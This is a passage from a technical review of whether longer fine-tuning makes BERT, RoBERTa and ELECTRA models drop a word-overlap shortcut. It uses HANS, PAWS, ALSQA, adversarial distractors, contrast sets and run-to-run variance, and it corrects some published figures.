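The models at either end of the table don't fit the pattern of adopting the shortcut early and abandoning it later very well. BERT-tiny still follows the shortcut almost always after six epochs. RoBERTa-large was already right on 81.4% of inconsistent examples after the first epoch, so if it ever relied on overlap as heavily as the others, it had mostly stopped by then.

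Some of the published figures need correcting or explaining. For RoBERTa-large, Bandel and colleagues print a late HEUR of 4.2, but their two accuracies give 7.2, the value in the table. Their appendix gives the change in HEUR as −42.8 for BERT-mini and −54.2 for BERT-medium, but the HEUR scores printed there give −62.9 and −34.1. Swapping the two models' early HANS results produces the printed changes, so the likely cause is an error in copying rows. The swap would not affect the conclusion, because balanced accuracy is between 49% and 52.3% for both models at both checkpoints.

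### How much ordinary accuracy changes

To show that ordinary accuracy doesn't reflect the improvement, Bandel and colleagues compare a 1% increase in BERT-large's MNLI accuracy with a 77% improvement in its HEUR score. This exaggerates the contrast, because the 1% is a difference in percentage points while the 77% is relative to the starting value. The gap is still large when both changes are measured as relative reductions in errors. BERT-large made 6% fewer errors on MNLI after six epochs than after one, and 39% fewer on HANS with both kinds of example weighted equally.

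The choice of early checkpoint also affects how much longer training appears to help. Most people would train for more than one epoch, and Tu and colleagues' curves show ordinary accuracy still rising after the first. Someone who normally stops after three epochs would want to know what three more would add. Bandel and colleagues plot BERT's HEUR score during training and describe a gradual decline, so some of the improvement between one epoch and six comes before the usual stopping point.

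### Paraphrase detection

The results on PAWS are much weaker. The table is laid out like the one for HANS. The first column of figures gives accuracy on Quora, and balanced accuracy is again computed from Bandel and colleagues' medians.

| Model | Quora accuracy | Consistent | Inconsistent | HEUR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 89.4 → 91.6 | 93.7 → 90.1 | 9.3 → 21.9 | 84.4 → 68.2 | 51.5 → 56.0 |
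| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 → 91.9 | 95.0 → 94.8 | 19.0 → 23.9 | 76.0 → 70.9 | 57.0 → 59.4 |
| ELECTRA-small | 87.7 → 90.1 | 93.2 → 91.6 | 6.2 → 10.6 | 87.0 → 81.0 | 49.7 → 51.1 |
| ELECTRA-base | 90.0 → 91.8 | 89.3 → 89.5 | 17.5 → 35.1 | 71.8 → 54.4 | 53.4 → 62.3 |
| ELECTRA-large | 90.8 → 92.5 | 98.4 → 93.7 | 23.9 → 42.0 | 74.5 → 51.7 | 61.2 → 67.9 |

All five models improve on inconsistent examples, but after six epochs they still misclassify most non-paraphrases as paraphrases. ELECTRA-large, the best of them, classifies only 42.0% of these pairs correctly. RoBERTa-base, which reached a balanced accuracy of 87.4% on HANS, reaches only 56.0% here after the same amount of training.

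ELECTRA-base improved most clearly. Its accuracy on inconsistent pairs doubled, from 17.5% to 35.1%, and its accuracy on consistent pairs did not fall. RoBERTa-large's accuracy on inconsistent pairs rose from 19.0% to 23.9%, which means it classified about 24 more of the 486 non-paraphrases correctly. When Tu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large with five seeds, its overall PAWS accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so a change of this size is not strong evidence that the model improved.

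Training for even longer doesn't seem to close the gap. RoBERTa-base's accuracies late in training, shown in the table, imply an overall accuracy of about 41%. Tu and colleagues, who trained the same model for up to 20 epochs, got 42.6%. They suspect that Quora has too few pairs like those in PAWS.

The claim that ordinary accuracy barely changes also holds less well on Quora, where accuracy rose by 1.7 to 2.8 points between the first and sixth epochs. RoBERTa-large's error rate fell by about a quarter, from 10.9% to 8.1%. Part of the improvement on PAWS may therefore be ordinary progress on a task the models had not finished learning after one epoch.

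### The learning rate at the early checkpoint

The two checkpoints probably differ in learning rate as well as in amount of training. In the runs of Bandel and colleagues, the learning rate for BERT and RoBERTa rose to its peak over the first 6% of the updates (the warm-up) and then fell linearly to zero. Every run in their list of settings lasted six epochs, so the early checkpoint most likely comes from partway through a run, when the learning rate was still high.

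In a run of T epochs with a warm-up of w epochs, the learning rate after t epochs, once the warm-up is over, is

rate(t) = peak × (T − t) / (T − w).

Here T is 6 epochs and the warm-up w is 6% of that, or 0.36 epochs. After one epoch, the learning rate is 5/5.64 of its peak, or about 89%. ELECTRA had no warm-up, so its rate is then 5/6 of the peak, or about 83%. At the late checkpoint, the rate is zero for all models.

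This matters because a model often improves when its learning rate falls, even if it sees little new data. While the rate is high, each batch still changes the weights substantially, so the checkpoint partly reflects the most recent batches. As the rate falls, the weights settle. In a run planned for one epoch, they would have settled by the end of that epoch, but in the early checkpoint they had barely begun to. Some of the fall in HEUR could therefore come from the lower learning rate rather than the five additional passes through the data. The gradual fall in HEUR doesn't help separate the two explanations, because the learning rate also fell gradually.

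A direct test would train some models for a single epoch, with the learning rate falling to zero by the end, and compare them with models trained for six. Bandel and colleagues don't report such runs. If the one-epoch models had HEUR scores as high as the early checkpoints, the number of epochs would be the cause.

The curves of Tu and colleagues are some evidence that more updates are the main reason for the improvement on HANS, at least for BERT-base. They give one learning rate and describe no schedule. If the rate was constant, a falling rate can't explain the improvement. If it fell linearly to zero over 20 epochs, it was still at about half its peak around epoch 10, when accuracy on HANS stopped rising, and the rest of the fall brought no further gain.

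### Is the effect "marginal"?

Bandel and colleagues present their result as a correction of earlier work. They write that Tu and colleagues found only a marginal benefit from larger models and longer fine-tuning. They describe the change in their own experiments as "consistent and non marginal".

This disagreement is mostly a misunderstanding. Tu and colleagues say that longer fine-tuning significantly improves results on the challenging examples. They use the word "marginal" for the gains on PAWS from larger models and more pretraining data.

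For BERT-base on the lexical overlap part of HANS, Tu and colleagues report an accuracy of 75.8% after long training, while the late checkpoint of Bandel and colleagues has a balanced accuracy of 52.8%. Tu and colleagues have the much better result, even though theirs is the paper that supposedly found a marginal effect. For RoBERTa-base, the two results are close, at 88.5% and 87.4%.

The effect is marginal for some models and tests but not for others. Between one epoch and six, balanced accuracy on HANS rose by 33 points for RoBERTa-base, 16 for BERT-large and 2 for BERT-base. On PAWS, the gains ranged from 1 to 9 points. The change in HEUR was more uniform, but in the smaller BERT models much of it came from making fewer errors on inconsistent examples and more on consistent ones.

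Bandel and colleagues also vary in how strongly they state the claim. Their abstract says that longer training leads models to abandon the shortcut, while their conclusion says only that longer training may reduce the shortcut's use. Their conference poster, *Lexical Generalization Improves with Model Size And Longer Training*, says that models "tend to abandon" it. The conclusion's wording fits the evidence best, since none of the models tested on PAWS had abandoned the shortcut after six epochs.

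### BERT-base in later studies

Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, compared five ways to make models trained on MNLI do better on HANS, including special architectures and selected subsets of the training data, and found larger models the most promising. They also tested models with ordinary fine-tuning after each of four epochs, and concluded that doing well on HANS takes longer training. For the larger models, the additional epochs barely changed accuracy on MNLI, which agrees with both earlier studies.

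Bhargava and colleagues report balanced accuracy on HANS, the average of the accuracies on its two labels, which makes their results on small models a useful check. BERT-mini averaged 52.3% over ten runs and BERT-medium 52% over five. Longer training clearly affected the smaller models' performance on MNLI, but not whether they could solve HANS. These results support the reading that BERT-mini never learned to tell the HANS pairs apart, although its HEUR score alone would suggest that it had lost most of its reliance on overlap by the sixth epoch.

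In their most surprising result, Bhargava and colleagues found that BERT-base's accuracy on HANS differed between two training programs. It averaged 54.0% over three runs with the standard program from HuggingFace, a widely used library, and 69% over 16 runs of four epochs with their own program. Accuracy on MNLI was about 84% with both, and the learning rates were similar. They don't identify the cause, though they suggest that batch size may explain why results varied more between runs with their own program. RoBERTa-base's accuracy on HANS differed less between the two programs (73.1% and 77.7%).

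Differences in software may explain part of the disagreement over BERT-base. Bandel and colleagues used HuggingFace's fine-tuning code and got a similarly low result, while Tu and colleagues used a different library. The 15-point difference from software is larger than the 8.7 points by which Tu and colleagues improved on earlier work, so we can learn little about the effect of training length by comparing papers.

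A more recent result is consistent with the curves. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI for three epochs with ten seeds. The model scored 52% on HANS and labelled about 95% of the pairs as entailment. They report that training beyond ten epochs at the same learning rate significantly improves the HANS results, but they give no figures.

The table lists the BERT-base results in order of training length. The figure for Bandel and colleagues is the balanced accuracy computed from their medians.

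| Study | Epochs | Runs | All of HANS | Lexical overlap part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | 3 | 10 | 52% | |
| Bhargava and colleagues, own program | 4 | 16 | 69% | |
| Bandel and colleagues | 6 | 6 | | 52.8% |
| Tu and colleagues | up to 20 | 5 | 62.5% | 75.8% |

Within a single setup, longer training helped in every study that checked, but the number of epochs alone doesn't determine the result. BERT-base can do better after four epochs in one setup than after six in another, even though the lexical overlap part, the only one Bandel and colleagues tested, was the easiest for Tu and colleagues' models.

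BERT-base may have scored near chance after six epochs because it had stopped predicting "entailment" for nearly every example but had not yet learned what to use instead. This fits the curves of Tu and colleagues, which rise until epoch 10, and the remark by Min and colleagues about training beyond ten epochs. If this explanation is right, continuing the six-epoch runs should raise accuracy on consistent and inconsistent examples together. Alternatively, some setups may leave BERT-base near chance however long it trains.

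The main experiment of Min and colleagues shows that a model can stop using the shortcut without becoming more accurate. They gave BERT-base each sentence together with a written-out graph of its meaning, which marks who does what to whom. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 83%. On HANS, the model labelled only about 13% of the pairs as entailments, and its accuracy was 47%, slightly worse than guessing. It must therefore have been right on about 10% of entailments and 84% of non-entailments, a HEUR score of roughly −73.

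Models that do fairly well on HANS may still favour entailment when they are unsure. Bhargava and colleagues trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on MNLI for four epochs, then picked training pairs on which the models had little confidence in the correct label. They inserted random characters into 30% of the content words in these pairs. BERT's accuracy rose by 18 points on entailments and fell by 29 on contradictions, while RoBERTa's rose by 12 and fell by 8. Deleting, swapping or replacing characters had similar effects on these two labels.

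Bhargava and colleagues suggest that the inserted characters hide the subtle signs of non-entailment, so the model relies on whatever word overlap remains. But the insertions also reduce that overlap, so a model that simply counted shared words should have answered "entailment" less often. After four epochs of training, the model did lean towards entailment, but the experiment can't show that word overlap is the cause.

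## Reading comprehension: its contrastive test sets and the effect of longer training

Bandel and colleagues found that training for six epochs instead of one made a large difference to some models on HANS and a smaller one on PAWS. The difference was smaller still in reading comprehension, their third task, where the HEUR score (accuracy on consistent examples minus accuracy on inconsistent ones) got slightly worse for some models.

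A reading comprehension model that relies on word overlap can look for the answer in the wrong place. For example, one SQuAD passage mentions that Nikola Tesla's uncles raised money in 1880 to help him "leave Gospić for Prague". The question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?". The sentence with the answer contains neither "city" nor "move", so a model that matches shared words might select a sentence about someone else moving to another city. In SQuAD 2.0, where some questions have no answer in the passage, such a model may also give an answer when there is none, just because the passage contains the question's words.

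### Distractor sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested whether models take their answers from the wrong sentence. They added a sentence to the end of each SQuAD paragraph that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. Their procedure, AddSent, has four steps:

1. A program changes the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. In "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
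2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. It turns the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and other crowdworkers remove any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the real answer.

The new sentence has four of the question's six content words. If several versions remain after the last step, AddSent uses the one that makes the model under test give its worst answer.

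Jia and Liang report F1, a score that gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. AddSent lowered the average F1 of 16 published models from 75.4% to 36.4%. Part of this drop comes from choosing the worst of several sentences for each model, but adding one of them at random still lowered the average to 46.6%. Crowdworkers lost only 3.4 points when the sentence was chosen at random. Among the questions that four of the models got right before AddSent and wrong afterwards, 96.6% of the wrong answers came from the added sentence.

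Two other results suggest that word overlap causes many of these errors. In one variant, a search program assembled ten words, usually gibberish, to confuse the model. The average F1 of the four models fell from about 76% to 6.7% when the program could use the question's own words, but only to 46.1% when it was limited to common English words. In the other result, BiDAF, a reading model from before BERT, was more likely to answer correctly despite the distractor when the question closely matched the real passage. Among the questions that it still got right after AddSent, 41.5% shared a four-word sequence with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong.

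Training on distractors didn't solve the problem. After Jia and Liang added distractors to BiDAF's training data, its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. But when they moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, F1 was only 39.2%. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers. AddSent-Diverse, a later version mentioned in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019), varies the distractors more to keep models from learning such patterns.

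Jia and Liang tested finished models, so their results don't show whether longer training helps. Comparing checkpoints on AddSent would take several runs, because scores vary with the random seed. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) found in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* that BERT-base's F1 varied 2.6 times as much between seeds on AddSent as on ordinary SQuAD questions, after correcting for the number of questions.

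### Contrast sets

A distractor leaves the correct answer unchanged and tests whether the model's answer changes anyway. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) instead made small edits to test items, usually to change the correct answer, and tested whether the model's answer changed with it. They call the group of edited items around one original a contrast set.

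Researchers who knew each dataset well, usually its creators, wrote the edits by hand. They didn't select edits by whether a model got them wrong, since that would tailor the test to one model's weaknesses. A small edit preserves most surface cues, including much of the word overlap, so a model that relies on those cues will tend to give the same answer before and after the edit.

Contrast consistency is the percentage of groups in which the model gets every item right, including the original. The table shows how to calculate it, using three pairs of questions from BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions that people typed into Google. The model's answers are invented for this example.

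| Original question | Correct | Model | Edited question | Correct | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the president live in the White House? | yes | yes | Did George Washington live in the White House? | no | yes |
| Did Deion Sanders ever win a world series? | no | no | Did Deion Sanders ever play in a world series? | yes | yes |
| Is "Fate and the Furious" the last movie? | no | yes | Is "Fate and the Furious" the first of multiple movies? | yes | yes |

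The model answers four of the six questions correctly, an accuracy of 67%. But it answers both questions correctly only in the Sanders pair, so its consistency is 33%.

Contrast consistency can distinguish models that HEUR or balanced accuracy alone cannot. Suppose each group has one example consistent with the shortcut and one inconsistent with it. A model that always follows the shortcut gets one right and one wrong in every group, so its contrast consistency is 0%. A model that guesses at random between two answers scores 25% on average. A model that is right 95% of the time scores about 90% if its errors are independent.

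Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, including five for reading comprehension. They tested one model on each, usually a fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa or similar network.

| Dataset | What its questions require | Score on original items | Score on edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Counting, sorting and arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Working out whom or what a pronoun refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
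| ROPES | Applying a described cause and effect to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Answering yes or no | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Knowing how long or how often things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref, accuracy for BoolQ, and the percentage of exactly correct answers for the other two. Consistency is hard to compare between datasets because the groups differ in size. A BoolQ group has almost five edited questions on average, while a ROPES group has one.

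Greater difficulty explains only part of the drop. When the researchers tested themselves on items that others had edited, their scores fell by 6.8 points on Quoref and 3.0 on ROPES, while the models' scores fell by about 15 points on both datasets.

In a sample of 100 edited DROP items, the model's F1 was 67.5% when the edit added a reasoning step, 53.2% when it reversed part of the meaning (such as changing "shortest" to "longest"), and 47.3% when it changed the order of events. Edits of the last two kinds can leave nearly all the words in place, so the lower scores fit a reliance on word overlap. But DROP's questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the paragraph, so the model may have relied on position instead.

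Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can show that a model fails but can't prove that the model understands, because nobody can write every possible edit. They didn't compare different lengths of training.

### How ALSQA works

In *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2022), Ho, Meissner and colleagues pointed out the lack of public challenge sets for this task. The same year, Bandel and colleagues introduced one for word overlap, ALSQA (Analyzing Lexically Similar QA).

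They started with questions from the SQuAD 2.0 development set and kept those whose overlap with the passage was 0.4 or less. Annotators then rewrote each question to raise its overlap above 0.85 while keeping its meaning in the context of the passage. If a question had no answer, the new version had to be unanswerable for the same reason. A program highlighted the shared words and checked the overlap. Annotators could skip questions they could not rewrite, which they did less than 10% of the time.

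Bandel and colleagues trained eight annotators and kept the five who did well on a test batch. They checked a quarter of each annotator's work by hand and used the work only if they approved at least 95% of what they checked. The finished set has 365 questions. They report 190 with an answer and 174 without, which is one short of the total.

Two of the questions are about a passage on the borders of southern California. The passage places the Colorado Desert and the Colorado River to the east, at the border with Arizona; the Mojave Desert at the border with Nevada; and the Mexican border to the south.

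- "What borders with the state of Nevada?" The answer is the Mojave Desert.
- "What is at the south border with Arizona?" This has no answer, because the passage places Arizona to the east.

Excluding function words and proper names, the content words are "border" and "state" in the first question and "south" and "border" in the second. The passage contains all of them, so both questions have an overlap of 100%. A model that judges by overlap would treat both as answerable and be wrong about the second. Other unanswerable questions swap roles, as many HANS pairs do. In one passage, Edward the Confessor makes Ralph an earl, and the question is who made Edward an earl.

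Every ALSQA question has an original version with the same meaning and low overlap, a control that HANS and PAWS lack. Comparing a model's errors on the two versions would distinguish reliance on overlap from a general tendency to predict "answerable". But Bandel and colleagues report results only for the rewritten questions.

The set also has two weaknesses. First, Bandel and colleagues measured overlap differently for the two kinds of question. For answerable questions, they compared the question with the sentence containing the answer and the sentences on either side. For unanswerable questions, they used the whole passage, so the shared words may be scattered over many sentences. A model could exploit this difference by checking whether the question's words occur close together, without understanding the question or the passage.

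Second, some of the labels are debatable. One question labeled unanswerable asks which important naval base on the Adriatic fell to the Normans. According to the passage, a Norman army invaded Dyrrachium, and this important base later "fell again to Byzantine hands". Many readers would conclude that Dyrrachium had fallen to the Normans. Bandel and colleagues give no human scores for ALSQA, so it's unclear how close to 100% a careful reader would get.

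### Training length on ALSQA

Bandel and colleagues trained two types of model on SQuAD 2.0. A classifier only decides whether the passage answers the question. A span predictor does the usual SQuAD task of marking the answer in the passage or abstaining. Bandel and colleagues scored both types on whether they correctly tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so a span predictor that marks the wrong words for an answerable question presumably still counts as correct.

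Each cell in the table gives the median of six runs after one epoch, then after six epochs. The last column is the mean of the two published accuracies, as in the tables for HANS and PAWS.

| Model | SQuAD 2.0 accuracy | Consistent | Inconsistent | HEUR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small, classifier | 72.3 → 72.9 | 89.5 → 89.7 | 31.4 → 32.6 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 60.5 → 61.2 |
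| ELECTRA-base, classifier | 83.5 → 83.5 | 90.8 → 90.5 | 53.7 → 54.6 | 37.1 → 35.9 | 72.3 → 72.6 |
| ELECTRA-large, classifier | 90.3 → 91.0 | 89.5 → 91.1 | 71.4 → 72.3 | 18.1 → 18.8 | 80.5 → 81.7 |
| ELECTRA-small, span | 70.5 → 76.4 | 86.6 → 82.0 | 44.0 → 56.0 | 42.6 → 26.0 | 65.3 → 69.0 |
| ELECTRA-base, span | 82.7 → 85.1 | 92.3 → 91.5 | 55.7 → 60.3 | 36.6 → 31.2 | 74.0 → 75.9 |
| ELECTRA-large, span | 89.3 → 91.6 | 91.0 → 89.4 | 70.6 → 77.7 | 20.4 → 11.7 | 80.8 → 83.6 |
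| RoBERTa-base, span | 84.8 → 86.2 | 86.3 → 87.1 | 67.4 → 66.9 | 18.9 → 20.2 | 76.9 → 77.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, span | 88.8 → 90.2 | 86.6 → 88.7 | 75.4 → 74.9 | 11.2 → 13.8 | 81.0 → 81.8 |

(For the early ELECTRA-small span predictor, the paper prints a HEUR of 42.0, but its two accuracies give 42.6.)

Longer training made almost no difference to the classifiers. ELECTRA-base's gain on inconsistent examples was one or two of the 174 unanswerable questions. ELECTRA-large's HEUR score got slightly worse, but only because its accuracy improved more on consistent examples than on inconsistent ones.

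The ELECTRA span predictors did improve. ELECTRA-large abstained correctly on 77.7% of unanswerable questions after six epochs, up from 70.6%, and lost only 1.6 points on answerable ones. RoBERTa's HEUR scores rose by 1.3 points for the base model and 2.6 for the large one. This rise came mostly from getting more answerable questions right, so it is not a sign that RoBERTa became worse at reading. Each RoBERTa model lost half a point on unanswerable questions, or about one question.

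With longer training, the three ELECTRA span predictors improved about as much on ALSQA as on ordinary SQuAD 2.0 questions, so the ALSQA results don't support the claim that ordinary accuracy hides the benefit of longer training. From the smallest model to the largest, balanced accuracy on ALSQA rose by 3.7, 1.9 and 2.8 points, while accuracy on ordinary SQuAD 2.0 questions rose by 5.9, 2.4 and 2.3 points. By contrast, RoBERTa-base gained 33 points in balanced accuracy on HANS but only 1.2 points on MNLI.

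Model size had a much larger effect than training length. After six epochs, the small ELECTRA classifier had a HEUR score of 57.1 and the large one had 18.8. Ordinary accuracy again showed the difference, at 72.9% for the small classifier and 91.0% for the large one. The paper's appendix says that the ELECTRA-base span predictor does better than ELECTRA-large on ordinary questions, but its own table shows ELECTRA-large ahead by more than six points.

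### Did the change happen within the first epoch?

Bandel and colleagues acknowledge that HEUR did not decrease for the ELECTRA-large classifier or the RoBERTa span predictors. They suggest that these models may have adopted the shortcut and dropped it before the first epoch ended. They report that halfway through that epoch, the HEUR scores were significantly worse, although ordinary accuracy was similar.

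They give figures only for the ELECTRA-large classifier. Its accuracy on ordinary questions was already 89.2% at the halfway point, and its HEUR score fell by 3.7 points between then and the end of training. This implies a score of about 22.5 halfway through the first epoch, about 18 after one epoch and about 19 after six. (The appendix says that HEUR was "lower" at the earlier stage, but the fall it describes requires a higher score.)

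A change of 3.7 points is small for a test of this size. If A(c) and A(i) are the accuracies on n(c) consistent and n(i) inconsistent examples, the standard error of HEUR from the choice of questions is

SE = √[A(c)(1 − A(c))/n(c) + A(i)(1 − A(i))/n(i)].

For ELECTRA-large after six epochs, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(0.911 × 0.089/190 + 0.723 × 0.277/174), or about 4 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is twice that, about 8 points either way. Taking the median of six runs doesn't reduce this error, because every run uses the same questions.

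As on PAWS, the margin can be smaller when comparing two checkpoints, because only the questions on which they differ count. For example, the ELECTRA-large span predictor, whose HEUR fell by 8.7 points, got about 12 more unanswerable questions right and about 3 fewer answerable ones. Suppose that 20 unanswerable questions went from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong, while 5 answerable questions went from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. The standard error of the change would then be about 3.5 points. With these invented but plausible numbers, the improvement is probably real, but a fall of 3.7 points could easily be chance. Publishing each checkpoint's answers to individual questions would show how many changed.

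Even if the 3.7 points are real, they are weak evidence that the model adopted a shortcut and then abandoned it. ELECTRA-large's estimated HEUR of 22.5 is far below BERT-large's 63.5 after one epoch on HANS, so ELECTRA-large did not rely strongly on overlap at that point. After six epochs, it still treated 28% of the unanswerable ALSQA questions as answerable.

Most of the learning may happen early because unanswerable questions with high overlap are probably much more common in SQuAD 2.0 than minority examples are in MNLI. A model may see thousands of such questions during the first epoch, so it may need fewer passes to learn that overlap is unreliable.

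### When reading models learn shortcuts

In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) controlled the share of questions that a shortcut can answer. They took SQuAD questions that closely match the sentence containing the answer and made two versions of each question's passage. In the hard version, a paraphrase replaces that sentence, so few of the question's words remain. The easy version includes the paraphrase and the original sentence, which lets a model find the answer by matching words. They made each paraphrase by machine-translating the sentence into German, then Chinese, then back into English.

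One question is "Why do these defections occur?" In the easy version, a sentence says that most of "these defections occur because of" economic or financial factors. In the hard version, the passage only says that such factors caused most of "these errors". BERT-base, trained on a mixture with 10% easy questions, answered the easy version correctly after 380 training steps and the hard version after 630.

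Lai and colleagues made a second dataset for a different shortcut, which is to pick the only person, place or date in the passage that fits a question beginning with "who", "where" or "when". They trained BERT-base and BiDAF on both datasets, with either 10% or 90% easy questions, and tracked the gap in F1 between easy and hard test questions.

In all eight cases, the gap widened quickly in the first few epochs. Whether it later narrowed depended largely on the training data. When 10% of the training questions were easy, the gap narrowed slightly in three of the four combinations of model and dataset, but when 90% were easy, it narrowed in only one and stayed about the same in the others. In one of the cases where it narrowed, BiDAF's gap on the second dataset peaked at 27 points and then fell to 24. Lai and colleagues suggest that once a shortcut answers most of the training questions, the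 few that remain do little to make the model learn anything harder.

These results support the claim that models learn shortcuts first, but show at most a small later recovery. They also suggest that further training helps mainly when the shortcut fails on many training examples. That would make MNLI an unfavourable case, yet RoBERTa-base improved greatly on HANS. Lai and colleagues trained on only 6,000 to 8,000 questions per dataset and didn't test RoBERTa, so data size or pretraining may explain the difference.

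The gap also differs from HEUR. Matching words helps the model little in the hard version, whereas in an inconsistent HANS pair it points to the wrong answer. The easy version of the word-matching dataset also gives the answer twice, so even a model that never matches words might find it easier. Some gap would then remain however long the training lasted.

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared shortcuts with one another. Part of their study used RACE and ReClor, two datasets in which a model chooses among four answers. One shortcut is to pick the option whose words overlap most with the passage and question. Another is to pick an option containing a word that is common in correct options, such as "and" in RACE. Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base only on questions where both shortcuts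 work, then tested them on questions where only one does.

With both models and both datasets, the models did better early in training on questions solvable only by word overlap, but by the end they did better on those solvable only by spotting a word common in correct options. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that these networks may be able to detect repeated words from the start, because their attention mechanism compares every word with every other. Learning that "and" is common in correct options takes hundreds of training steps.

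Another surface cue overtook the overlap shortcut in this experiment, even though no training question contradicted that shortcut. ALSQA could miss such a change because it varies only whether overlap gives the right answer.

To compare how easy the shortcuts are to learn, Shinoda and colleagues trained models on growing portions of a dataset and measured how well each model predicted the answers in the next portion. They express the total error in bits, and a lower total means the model learned faster. For BERT on RACE, the total was 520 bits when only the telltale word worked and 4,160 bits when only overlap worked, so the telltale word was much easier to learn overall, although overlap had an early lead.

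On SQuAD, where models mark the answer in the passage, they preferred looking in the first sentence over both word matching and picking the only phrase of the right type, and this preference lasted throughout training. Shinoda and colleagues also varied the proportion of training questions that contradict each shortcut. The easier a shortcut was to learn, the smaller the proportion models needed to do equally well on questions where it works and questions where it fails. For shortcuts that were harder to learn, they found that adjusting this proportion was not enough to stop models from learning them.

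## Variation between training runs and between checkpoints

Bandel and colleagues compared one epoch of fine-tuning with six epochs, using six runs per model. Whether six runs are enough depends on how much results vary between runs with the same data, model and number of epochs. Results barely vary on MNLI, but on parts of HANS two such runs can differ as much as an early and a late checkpoint.

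### One hundred runs of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, for three epochs each. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the small added layer and the order of the training examples.

Across the 100 runs, accuracy on the MNLI development set ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All the runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs, and all were wrong on 526.

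Accuracy on most parts of HANS was also similar from run to run. The exception was the inconsistent lexical overlap pairs, where accuracy had a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. The table shows the results for the five templates of these pairs.

| Inconsistent template | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
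| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

After the same three epochs of training, one run scored 0.0% on the swapped pairs and another scored 66.2%. The single BERT model in the original HANS experiment also scored 0% on these pairs, and now looks like a fairly unlucky run. It scored 16% on the five templates combined, one standard deviation below the mean of the 100 runs.

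Accuracy on the consistent lexical overlap pairs stayed between 93% and 98%. The best run on the inconsistent pairs scored 55% on them, so its balanced accuracy was at least 74%, while the worst scored 5%, for a balanced accuracy of at most 52%. This gap is larger than the 16 points that BERT-large gained between one epoch and six.

### Ten seeds per model, and neighbouring checkpoints

Zhou and colleagues checked whether the problem is specific to BERT. They trained eight models on MNLI and SNLI, with ten random seeds each, and tested them on 15 inference datasets. Scores on small test sets naturally vary more, so they adjusted for size:

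normalised deviation = [SD(test set) / SD(MNLI)] × √[size(test set) / size(MNLI)],

where SD is the standard deviation over the ten seeds. A value of 1 means that the test set is as stable as MNLI. The highest value was 27, for RoBERTa-large on a set of numerical reasoning problems. On HANS, the highest was 18, for BERT-large.

Before this adjustment, BERT-large's standard deviation was 1.8 points on HANS and 0.17 on MNLI. The HANS figure covers the whole test set, while the 12 points in the 100 BERT runs are for the inconsistent lexical overlap pairs, which make up a sixth of it. A 12-point change on those pairs moves the total by 2 points, so overall HANS accuracy can look fairly steady while accuracy on the pairs that matter most for word overlap varies widely.

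Zhou and colleagues also saved a checkpoint every 500 updates, about a twenty-fifth of an epoch on MNLI. Accuracy on MNLI rose smoothly, but on HANS and the numerical set it fluctuated throughout training. On the numerical set, two neighbouring checkpoints of the same run could differ greatly in accuracy. A comparison between epoch 1 and epoch 6 of a single run may therefore depend on when the researcher saved the weights.

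They then ranked each run's checkpoints by accuracy on every test set and compared the rankings. The correlation was above 0.95 between the ordinary test sets but much lower between ordinary and diagnostic sets, especially for the numerical set and one designed to test word overlap. Noise in the MNLI scores can't be the main reason for the lower correlations, because then the ordinary sets would not correlate so strongly with each other.

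### Why scores on templated test sets swing

Suppose a test set has N items, and let C(i) be 1 if the model gets item i right and 0 if it doesn't. Accuracy is the average of these values. Over many training runs, its variance is

Var(accuracy) = [Σ Var(C(i)) + 2 Σ Cov(C(i), C(j))] / N²,

where the second sum covers every pair of different items. The first sum measures how unpredictable the model is on each item separately. The second measures whether items tend to be right or wrong in the same runs.

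If a test set has 1,000 items and the model gets each one right in half of all runs, each item has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the items are independent, the covariances are zero and the variance of accuracy is 250 / 1,000,000, or 0.00025. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 1.6 percentage points.

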